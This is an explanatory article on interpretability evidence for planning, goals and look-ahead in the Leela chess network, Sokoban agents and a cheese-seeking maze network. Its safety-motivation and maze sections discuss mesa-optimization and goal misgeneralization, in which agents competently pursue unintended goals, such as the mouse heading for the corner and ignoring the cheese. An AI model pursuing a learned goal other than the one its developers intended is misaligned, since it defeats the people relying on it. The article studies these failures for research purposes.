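# Evidence of planning and look-ahead inside game-playing neural networks

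## What planning inside a network means and how it is tested

A conventional chess program chooses a move by playing out possible continuations on an internal board and comparing the resulting positions. Some neural networks play games or solve puzzles well without such a program. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks turn inputs into outputs, have examined the internals of several of these networks to find out how they do it. Training may have produced the same general kind of calculation inside the network, or it may have produced a very large set of rules of thumb, and the two can result in similar play.

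Researchers have studied three cases unusually closely: the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, recurrent networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a network that navigates mazes.

### Strong moves from one forward pass

All three are policy networks, which take the current state of a game and output a probability for each possible move. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights fixed during training, then passes the results to the next. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. The weights stay the same from position to position while the activations change, so any information the network computes about the future of a particular game has to be in the activations.

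People normally run Leela with Monte Carlo tree search, a program that builds a tree of possible continuations and uses the network to decide which branches to extend. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used the network without the search. With one forward pass per position, it still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *38.3* (2024), Erik Jenner started from the puzzle that networks now play good chess with a single forward pass per move and no search tree.

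The network could be working out consequences, recognising situations, or doing both, as strong human players do. Its architecture limits what it can work out. Leela's network is a transformer, the design that language models also use, and NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that information in a transformer only flows upward through the layers. This puts a hard cap on the number of successive steps. Because the layers do not share weights, the network also has to learn a subroutine separately at each depth where it needs it. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, which rules out a long serial search but allows a short calculation, or several in parallel. The Sokoban networks can take more successive steps because they are recurrent. The one that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free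 Reinforcement Learning* runs the same layers three times before each action and carries its internal state over to the next one.

The Sokoban network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, that is, from reward alone, with no built-in component that predicts the results of actions. The missing "model" is a model of the environment, which DeepMind's MuZero has and uses for tree search. "Model-free" describes the network's design, not what it learned in training, so Bush and colleagues could reasonably ask whether a model-free agent had learned to plan. By contrast, Leela's developers trained this version of Leela on the results of tree searches by an earlier model. A network could match those results by learning to look ahead, or by learning to recognise the kinds of positions in which search favours a given move.

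### From heuristic to planning algorithm

"Planning" covers several abilities, and a network can have some of them without the others. Much of the disagreement over these networks is about which of these abilities an experiment has shown.

A heuristic maps features of the current state to a move or an evaluation without working out what could happen next. An example from chess is "put rooks on open files". Heuristics can be subtle, and a few thousand of them combined can produce very strong play.

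A goal representation is a set of activations that encodes what the agent is trying to reach, such as the location of a maze's exit. An agent can have one and still choose its moves by heuristics. For example, the rule "step towards the exit unless there is a wall" uses a goal but doesn't involve predicting future states. So finding a goal representation inside a network is not by itself evidence of planning.

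Look-ahead means using a representation of possible future moves or states to choose the present move. A network that encodes its likely next move but does not use this information to choose its current one is not looking ahead. Look-ahead requires only one line of play, whereas search generates and compares more than one. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction. They tested whether Leela looks ahead along a single line but did not test whether it compares alternatives.

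A plan is a represented sequence of future actions that influences what the agent does. A planning algorithm builds such sequences and judges them by their predicted results. A driver who follows a printed route has a plan but has done no planning. Similarly, a network that recalls a familiar sequence of moves could have a plan without having done any planning.

In Bush and colleagues' test, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence how it acts. They compare this definition with older ones. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. Neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually require the agent to consult an explicit world model, but Bush and colleagues drop that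 requirement and allow the agent to predict consequences by any method.

Evaluation is the hardest condition to test. Researchers can test for plan formation by looking for plans in the network's activations, and for influence by altering those activations and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. But evaluation is a step in a process, and the activations may contain a good plan without showing how the network produced it. The conditions also do not specify how many plans an agent must consider. An agent that drafts one plan, finds a flaw and repairs it would meet them, even if it never holds two complete plans at once.

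### Why researchers ask

Much of the interest in whether networks plan comes from concern about AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Planning algorithms fit this definition, and so does the training process that adjusts a network's weights. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to give good results in training, not one that a person wrote down.

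One example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether it aims for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate very competently to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search that produced this design took place in the designer's head, not in the cap. This is the reason to examine a network's internals instead of watching it play. Small games are a good starting point because researchers know what a planning algorithm for chess or mazes looks like. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a project to train transformers on mazes for this reason. However, look-ahead alone would not make a network a mesa-optimizer,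 because Hubinger and colleagues require both a search and an explicit objective.

### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to judge against procedures whose workings are fully known.

A lookup table with a move for every chess position would be impossibly large, but if someone could fill one in by running a perfect search program on every position, it would play exactly as that program does. It would still fail all three conditions, because using it means finding a row and reading off a move. All the planning would have happened earlier, when someone made the table. Using chess openings as an example, NicholasKees and janus note that a program that searches can be much shorter than a book of memorised answers but needs more computation to run. If the table stored whole sequences of moves and the player followed them, it would contain plans and the plans would influence action, but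 nothing would evaluate them.

A rule for knight forks is closer to what people suspect Leela of doing. In a fork, a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once and the opponent can save only one. The rule is to move a knight to any square from which it attacks both king and queen. Jenner and colleagues use forks as their example of a move that a network could choose from the geometry of the current board. The benefit comes two moves later, when the knight takes the queen, but the rule does not represent that capture. This is a simple multi-move pattern, a learned configuration that takes later moves into account without calculating them for the case at hand. It meets none of the three conditions. It also predictably loses the knight when an enemy bishop on the far side of the board guards the forking square.

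Explicit tree search is at the other end. The program lists the legal moves, applies the rules of chess to get the position after each one, lists the replies, and continues to some depth. It scores the final positions and passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best option at every turn. Then it plays the move with the best score. The candidate plans, their predicted consequences and the comparison between them are all visible in the program's memory. Tree search therefore meets every condition, including the stricter ones of Hubinger and colleagues.

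The awkward case is a maze solver that fills in dead ends. Suppose a corridor runs from the start to a junction, where one branch leads to the exit and the other ends at a wall after three cells. The last cell of the short branch has walls on three sides, so the algorithm fills it in. That closes the cell before it on three sides, so the algorithm fills that one too, and then the next. It stops at the junction, which still has two openings. The algorithm never fills the start or the exit. In a maze without loops, repeating this at every dead end leaves exactly one path, which the traveller follows.

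There is a decent argument that this is planning. The path represents a sequence of future steps and guides the traveller, and if someone moves the exit, the algorithm leaves a different path. Each filled cell also correctly records that anyone who enters it will have to come back out. Yet the algorithm never proposes or scores a route. It repeatedly applies one local rule, filling any cell closed on three sides. The rule looks like a heuristic on its own, but repeating it produces the whole path.

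| Procedure | Forms a plan? | Evaluates it by predicted consequences? | Plan influences action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of single moves | No | No | No plan to follow |
| Knight-fork rule | No | No | No plan to follow |
| Dead-end filling | Yes, as the path left over | Depends on what counts as predicting | Yes |
| Explicit tree search | Yes, many | Yes | Yes |

Writers on search have run into the same difficulty. NicholasKees and janus argue that a search can run over the constraints of a problem instead of over candidate solutions, so a researcher who looks only for candidate solutions will miss it. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a forum post on the same problem, lists ten possible substeps of search, including eliminating options. Its author reaches a definition that covers everything people reasonably call search, but concludes that it is useless because it gives no guidance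 on what to look for in a network. On the narrower definition adopted above, dead-end filling is not search, because it compares no lines of play. Whether it is planning depends on how broadly one reads the condition about evaluation. Bush and colleagues allow any method of prediction, so a broad reading can include dead-end filling. Hubinger and colleagues require options to be scored against an explicit objective, which dead-end filling does not do.

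In a maze with loops, two routes can reach the exit. Neither is a dead end, so the algorithm keeps both and has no way to choose the shorter one.

Some real networks come close to this case. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a recurrent network that takes a picture of a maze and returns a picture of the solution. Its output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. In mazes with loops it made that algorithm's characteristic mistake and left the loops in its answer, and extra iterations did not help. Every training maze had its start in a dead end, and when they let the start have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling can solve those mazes, so the network had learned something close to the algorithm but not the algorithm itself,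 and the 98.8% match in output was not enough to show the difference. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent maze solver in which changes to the internal state seem to begin at the dead ends and work inward in parallel, though the evidence for this is visual inspection of the activations.

### Probes and interventions

Four methods carry nearly all the evidence on the chess and Sokoban networks. One of them reads activations and the other three change them.

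A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. They run the network on many states and save the activations from one place in the network. They label each state with the fact, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square, which they can look up once the game is over. They then train the probe on some of the states and test it on the rest. In a linear probe, each possible answer *k* has its own list of weights *w<sub>k</sub>*. The probe multiplies these weights by the activations *g* entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest score.

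Probes need a baseline, because a probe can learn to solve part of the problem itself. Bush and colleagues trained identical probes on the raw game board. Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights, where they predicted a future move's target square (where the piece lands) with 15% accuracy, against 92% on the real network. Such a gap shows that the trained network makes the information available in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" in a chess network that might actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes could read the opponent's future moves from Leela even where interventions gave no conclusive evidence that those moves affected the output. Negative results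 are even weaker evidence, since the information may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

The future moves of a purely heuristic agent are also predictable, so predicting an agent's moves with a probe is not enough to show that it plans. For example, if an agent always hugs the left wall, a good enough probe can predict where it will be in five steps even if it has no plan.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information stored at a particular place inside it. The researcher takes a "clean" position and makes a "corrupted" copy with a small change, such as one pawn moved. The network runs on both. It then runs on the clean position again, but this time the researcher replaces the activations at the chosen place with those from the corrupted run. If the output changes a lot, that place carried information that the output depends on and that differed between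 the two positions. What the test can show depends heavily on the choice of corruption. Jenner and colleagues wanted changes whose importance only a deeper reading of the position would reveal, so they generated many at random and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the output of a smaller, weaker network.

Patching locates information that matters but doesn't reveal its content. It can also miss information stored in two places, because overwriting one copy leaves the other intact. Cruz warns that patching may overlook indirect effects spread over several components.

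Studies of Leela report the size of such effects in log odds. For a move with probability *p*, the log odds are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are zero. Jenner and colleagues report an average fall of 1.88 for one of their interventions. Starting from 50%, the new log odds are −1.88, and converting back gives

*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>1.88</sup>) ≈ 1/(1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. Put differently, a fall of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.55 wherever they began. A move at 95% would drop to about 74%, and one at 10% to under 2%. The unit is convenient because it treats confident and unconfident predictions on the same scale, but the same fall can be decisive in one position and harmless in another where the best move stays on top.

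In ablation, or knockout, researchers remove a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and compare performance before and after. This needs no corrupted position and can target something as small as a single connection between two squares of the chessboard. A large drop in performance shows that the output depended on the component, but not that the component did the planning, since the network may need it for any move, planned or not. Ablating comparable components chosen at random helps to separate a specific effect from general damage. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other components may compensate.

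In steering, the researcher pushes activations or weights towards a chosen behaviour instead of removing something. Bush and colleagues used vectors from their own probes to steer the Sokoban network. To make it represent "a box will leave this square to the right", they added the probe's weight vector for that answer to the activations at that square, *g′* = *g* + *w<sub>k</sub>*, and checked whether the agent then took the intended route. They repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect.

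Successful steering is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that changing the representation changes behaviour in the predicted direction. The evidence is stronger still when the same vector works for both reading and steering. But steering provides little evidence about where the representation came from, since a hand-written plan can guide an agent that would never have made one. To demonstrate search in particular, researchers have to show that the network represents alternatives and that its choice depends on how they compare. None of the four methods shows this on its own.

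### Three hypotheses

The findings from all three networks bear on three rival pictures of what training has produced.

If a network performs localized search, a small, identifiable set of its components generates future lines of play and compares them. Probes on those components should recover later moves, and ideally also lines that the network evaluated but did not choose. Patching or ablating the components should harm play most in positions that require calculation, and little where the right move is obvious. Changing the represented outcome of one line should shift the network's choice towards another.

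A more modest claim is that the network has a localized goal representation, meaning that a small set of activations encodes where the agent is headed and the rest of the network gets it there. If so, probes should find the target's location in a few places. Editing the encoded location should send the agent competently to the new one, while removing it should leave the agent moving sensibly but without direction. These results would not show how the agent finds its route, so a localized goal is compatible with both search and heuristics.

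If a network uses distributed heuristics, many rules each add a little to a move's score, and their sum resembles planning on the positions that training covered. Probes may still do well, as the left-wall agent illustrates. Interventions at any single place should have small or inconsistent effects, and steering should only partly work. Errors should cluster in positions that look like a familiar winning pattern but contain an unusual detail that makes the pattern fail, as the distant bishop does with the fork.

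This last picture combines two separate properties, being distributed and being heuristic. A network could spread a genuine search over hundreds of components, and removing them one at a time would then have the same weak effects as removing heuristics. A single heuristic could also sit in one place, so that removing it has a dramatic effect. Telling search from heuristics therefore requires evidence of what the components compute, not just where they are. The most informative positions for this are those where recognition and calculation lead to different moves.

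## Goals: what the maze-solving network steers towards

Of the three networks, the maze solver has produced the clearest evidence about goals but the least about plans. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policy networks to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The game normally puts the cheese in a random spot, but they put it in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they tested the trained agent with the cheese in random places again, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

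This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal in conditions unlike those of its training. An agent can also fail by losing its skills, for example by getting stuck against a wall, but the mouse still finds its way through unfamiliar mazes to an empty corner. As with the agent that learned to reach red doors, nothing in training distinguished the intended goal from the one the mouse learned.

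The formal definition of goal misgeneralization concerns only behaviour. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment, but pursuit of some reward still explains its path better than a fixed policy with no particular aim. In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. An agent can meet this definition without storing a goal internally, and Langosco and colleagues state that their paper does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

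Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese placed at random within a larger top-right region. The tendency to head for the corner weakened as the region grew, but it persisted until the region was quite large, which surprised them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give one reason such tendencies can survive training. If returns run from 0 to 1, and reaching the corner and reaching the cheese require different behaviour in only one training maze in 200, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.005 in average return. Training that stops once a policy is within 0.005 of the best possible average return could therefore stop with this one.

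Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training mazes, looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy that is nearly optimal against an ideal adversary cannot misgeneralize this way. In their experiments, practical versions of the method reduced misgeneralization but did not always eliminate it.

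### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of the Langosco network that was trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. This network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

The network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: moving in each of the four directions and doing nothing. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each output number from a small patch of the layer below and uses the same weights for every patch, so its output is a grid with roughly the same layout as the image. Each layer produces many such grids, called channels. Halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. The network has no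 memory, so it chooses each of the mouse's moves from the current image alone.

To find out what decides between cheese and corner, Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 random mazes. They kept those with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part ways, and dropped those with the cheese already in the 5×5 region. This left 5,239 runs, and in 71.4% of them the mouse reached the cheese. A logistic regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, raised the accuracy of prediction from 71.4% to 82.4% using three distances:

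- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The team's earlier forum post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

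Of these features, straight-line distance from the decision square is the most relevant to planning. An agent that compared routes would consider how many steps each one took, so a wall between the mouse and nearby cheese should make the cheese less attractive, however close it looks. Mini and colleagues find that visual closeness affects the mouse's decision even after allowing for the number of steps. They had predicted this from shard theory, the hypothesis that reinforcement learning produces agents with many separate influences on their decisions, each activated by particular situations.

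The effect of straight-line distance was correctly predicted in advance, which counts somewhat in its favor, but the effect is small. Dropping it from the regression reduces accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese are also strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. The same regression on 13 of Langosco's networks adds little support. More steps made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese in all 13, but the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

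Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues multiple goals that depend on context. The regression shows that the mouse's choice between the cheese and the top-right corner isn't random. However, a single rule such as "go up and right unless there is cheese close by" would produce much the same statistics, and the team found mazes in which the mouse goes to neither place. Evidence that the network represents a goal has to come from its activations.

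### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The team found the relevant activations largely by inspecting them visually. They ran the network on pairs of images, identical except that one had no cheese, and noted which activations changed. Among the affected channels halfway through the network, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese around a fixed maze, the positive patch moved with it. The team then inspected all 128 channels at that layer and found eleven that visibly tracked the cheese.

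A channel that tracks the cheese could also carry other information, such as the layout of nearby walls. To check, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as though the cheese were at that location in the first maze.

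Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence behaviour mostly, though not entirely, by carrying information about where the cheese is.

A second measurement, the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, gives a weaker result.

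| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese location differs. But if these channels carried only the cheese location, the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is instead higher than the figure for the random channels. The team admits that these results are weaker than the hypothesis predicts. They suspect they picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind. They also note that an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

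### Moving the target by hand

Mini and colleagues then tried to steer the mouse by changing a single activation out of 32,768. They picked a square in the maze, set the corresponding cell in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the rest of the forward pass run normally. In many mazes, the mouse walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese.

It did not always work. To measure how well it did, they took the shortest path from the start to the target and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step along it:

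*P* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Over all target squares in 13×13 mazes, this geometric mean averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one cell in each to +1.0. The measure is useful for comparing interventions on the same mazes, but it is a poor guide to how often the mouse reaches the target. For example, suppose a path has 20 steps and the network gives each correct step a probability of 0.95, except at one fork, where it gives the correct branch only 0.02. The geometric mean is 0.78, but the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target is below 1%.

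Editing one channel made the target easier to reach than leaving the network alone. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and putting real cheese on the target square worked best.

The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and it was easiest to steer towards targets near the path from there to the top-right corner. Targets further from that path scored lower, although editing still improved on the unedited network at every distance. Patching showed the same pattern. When the team patched in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse still went to the top right in most of their examples.

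The unedited network also often fails to steer towards real cheese when it is far from the corner. This is some evidence that the edit works through the network's ordinary response to cheese. If the edit simply overpowered the rest of the network, there would be less reason to expect it to fail in the same places as real cheese.

### Subtracting the cheese

Another intervention uses the pairs of images with and without cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the network on both images with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They call the difference the cheese vector:

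*v* = *A*(maze with cheese) − *A*(same maze without cheese).

They then subtracted *v* from the activations at every later step. At the starting square, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese by definition. At other squares it may not, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction substantially lowered the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. When they added random numbers of similar size instead, the mouse behaved somewhat incoherently, so the effect does not come from disrupting the activations in general.

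Two further results suggest that subtracting the cheese vector mostly stops the network from detecting the cheese, rather than removing the cheese as a goal. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first, and in many mazes the edited network behaves exactly as the normal one does when there is no cheese. There are exceptions, so this account is incomplete. Adding the vector might have made the mouse seek the cheese more often, but it had no effect.

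A reader of the forum post raised the same issue about channel 55, asking why the team called it part of a motivation and not just a belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards the cheese, so an edit that changes the cheese's perceived location also changes the motivation. The answer makes little difference under the definition of a goal representation used here, because channel 55 encodes the location of something the mouse often tries to reach, and editing it changes where the mouse goes. But the edits change where the cheese appears to be, not how much the mouse values it.

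The team made a similar vector for the corner, using a version of the maze with an open path that reached further into the top right. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. They found no set of channels for the corner comparable to the eleven for the cheese. The misgeneralized goal of reaching the corner is therefore less well understood than the intended goal of reaching the cheese.

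### Redundant, distributed and retargetable

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representation as redundant, distributed and retargetable. One activation can redirect the mouse even though the goal is spread over many, because increasing an activation can add much more to the total signal than deleting it removes. Suppose that later layers add up signals from twenty channels about where the cheese is. Setting one channel to zero removes a twentieth of the total, and the rest still point to the right square. Giving that channel a very large value at a different square may be enough to outweigh the other nineteen.

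When Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse's pull towards the cheese became reliably but only slightly weaker. Other components evidently carry enough information about the cheese to sustain most of that pull, so a channel that can redirect the mouse need not be the only place where the network stores the goal. In the tests of path probability, the team removed the cheese from the mazes to reduce noise. This also made redirection easier, because no other channel was tracking real cheese elsewhere.

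The eleven channels are only partly redundant, because they overlap in what they encode but do not all affect behaviour in the same way. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze, and the team found signs that later layers use it differently.

The main argument for "distributed" is that real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than edits to all eleven channels do. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. That is likely, but some of the gap could come from the edits. Real cheese produces a natural pattern of activations across each channel, while the edit sets one cell to an invented value. Copying the full natural pattern for each target into the eleven channels and comparing the result with real cheese would show how much of the gap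 comes from the edits.

The goal is partly localized. Eleven of the 128 channels give partial control over it, but no single one of them is essential. This fits the hypothesis of a localized goal representation fairly well, but not the strongest form of it, in which editing a few activations would send the agent competently to any square.

### From a marked square to a route

To get the mouse to the cheese, some other part of the network has to combine the cheese's location with the layout of the walls and choose each step, which it could do in very different ways.

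One network might find a path by spreading a signal outwards from the marked square along the open corridors until it reaches the mouse, which then steps in the direction the signal came from. Another might apply a local rule at each junction, such as taking the open corridor that points most nearly towards the marked square. Both could have identical cheese channels, and editing channel 55 would redirect the mouse in both, so retargeting cannot distinguish them. The mazes make the two harder to tell apart because they have no loops, so each square has only one direct route to it, which dead-end filling would find.

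At a junction where the correct corridor first leads away from the cheese, a network that finds paths would send the mouse down that corridor, while one that follows the local rule would send it the wrong way. Mini and colleagues average their scores over all target squares without separating out these cases, so the scores don't show which kind of network they studied.

The closest thing to such a test is *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a July 2023 follow-up post on the same network. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, placed so that the route to the cheese goes up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the route went up and 1.9 when it went right. High totals also coincided with an upward route in other mazes. Channel 73 behaved in almost the same way for routes to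 the right. By this layer, the network has turned the picture of the maze into something like directions, which depend on the walls as well as on where the cheese is.

The directions are reliable only when the cheese is in the training region. There, a high total in channel 121 meant the cheese was almost certainly up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes with a high total, but usually did not find the cheese. A further experiment tested whether the channel was causing this, using 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of runs in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

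The author hypothesizes that many components each push the network in a direction, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. This would not show how the network computed each push. A push could come from a heuristic, as the hypothesis seems to suggest, or from a path-finding calculation.

The architecture limits that calculation. As the forum post explains, convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring cells, and the network has no long-range connections until the end. A corridor that winds through dozens of squares is too long to trace one square at a time in 15 layers. However, later layers work on coarser grids, so each step there covers more ground, and the network recalculates after every move. A short-range path-finder combined with a general tendency to go up and right would probably do well on the training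 mazes, as would a good set of local rules.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of the Sokoban network, makes a related criticism of Mini and colleagues and several similar studies. It argues that they identify which concepts a network represents but do not analyse the algorithm the network has learned. That is a fair description of the evidence on the maze network.

### Later maze studies

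The main experiments on the cheese network date from 2023 and build on an older behavioural result. Later studies have mostly extended the work to other agents instead of repeating it.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. The closest replication, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found the same preference in a simplified 5×5 maze without dead ends. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a forum post from September 2024, examined the internals of an agent in cheese mazes and found that closeness to the cheese had its greatest influence in the later layers. This is consistent with a network that first locates the cheese and then weighs it against other attractions.

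Other researchers looked for maps inside different kinds of network. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. It found individual features that encode a connection between two particular neighbouring squares. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on a language model moving around a grid. The probes could roughly locate both the agent and its goal, with best guesses less than two squares off on average, even on 15×15 grids. A path search would need both a map of connections and a goal location, but so would many simpler methods.

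The most direct extension of Mini and colleagues' work is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. It trains a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on a game in which the agent may have to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths, and no target had its own channels, as the cheese did in the maze-solving network.

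Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could change the agent's target. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time without an offset. With an offset of +4.8 in the last convolutional layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time and could still navigate the maze. The red key was harder to select, and the best offset in that layer got the agent to it in only 52% of trials.

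Large offsets push the network into states it may never enter on its own, so their effects are weak evidence of how it normally picks a target. An edit that kept activations within their normal range gave a clearer result. In ordinary play, some channels had strongly negative activations in the areas the agent still had to visit, and these rose towards zero as it collected each key. Setting the activations for three arms of the maze to zero always sent the agent to the remaining arm. It avoided the zeroed arms whichever object they contained, so the edit acted on locations and not on the identity of the target.

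The agent's normal behaviour in the maze without locks is also relevant to whether it plans. The way to the gem was open, so a search for the shortest route would have skipped all three keys. The agent still usually collected the blue key first, as training had required. It may have been following a learned order without comparing routes, or it may have come to treat the keys as goals in themselves. In the second case, it could have been searching competently for a route to the blue key.

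## Look-ahead: future moves inside the chess network

The cheese channels mark where the mouse is headed, but nobody has found the steps of its route among the maze network's activations. Jenner and colleagues present evidence of such steps in the chess network Leela. They argue that when Leela chooses a move in certain difficult positions, its activations already represent the move it will make on its following turn, and that the present choice depends on this representation. If both claims are right, Leela looks ahead in those positions.

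One of their puzzles illustrates most of the argument. It is White's turn, and the black king is in the corner, on h8. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. The knight gives check and the white queen keeps the king from escaping to g8, so Black has to capture. The capture opens the file in front of the king, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. These studies count each side's moves separately, so the sequence is three moves long: knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. White loses a knight on the second move, so the first would be a blunder if the rook could not then give checkmate.

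### The network and the engine around it

Leela's network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A transformer that processes language keeps a separate set of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Leela treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token, so every layer holds 768 numbers for each square. This makes the network unusually convenient to study, because researchers can change the numbers for one square in one layer without changing those for the other squares in that layer.

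The input records which piece stands on each square and whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent. It also marks which squares some piece could reach from each square in one move, so the network does not have to learn the basic geometry of chess. The squares then exchange information through attention, with 24 attention heads in each layer. In each head, every square assigns a weight to each of the 64 squares and takes in information from them in proportion to those weights. For a given position, one head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and all 360 heads together have about 1.5 million. Setting one weight to zero stops information from flowing from one square to another within that head.

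After the last layer, the network scores the moves. From each square's activations it computes two lists of 768 numbers, *a* for the square's role as the start of a move and *b* for its role as the target. To score a move from square *s* to square *t*, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

score(*s* → *t*) = *a<sub>s</sub>* · *b<sub>t</sub>*.

It then drops the illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. So the score of the knight move depends directly on only two squares, the one the knight leaves and g6. The rook's later arrival on h4 can raise that score only if information about it reaches one of those two squares before the score is computed. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this design that the network might also keep information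 about future moves on the squares those moves involve, and they built their experiments around that guess.

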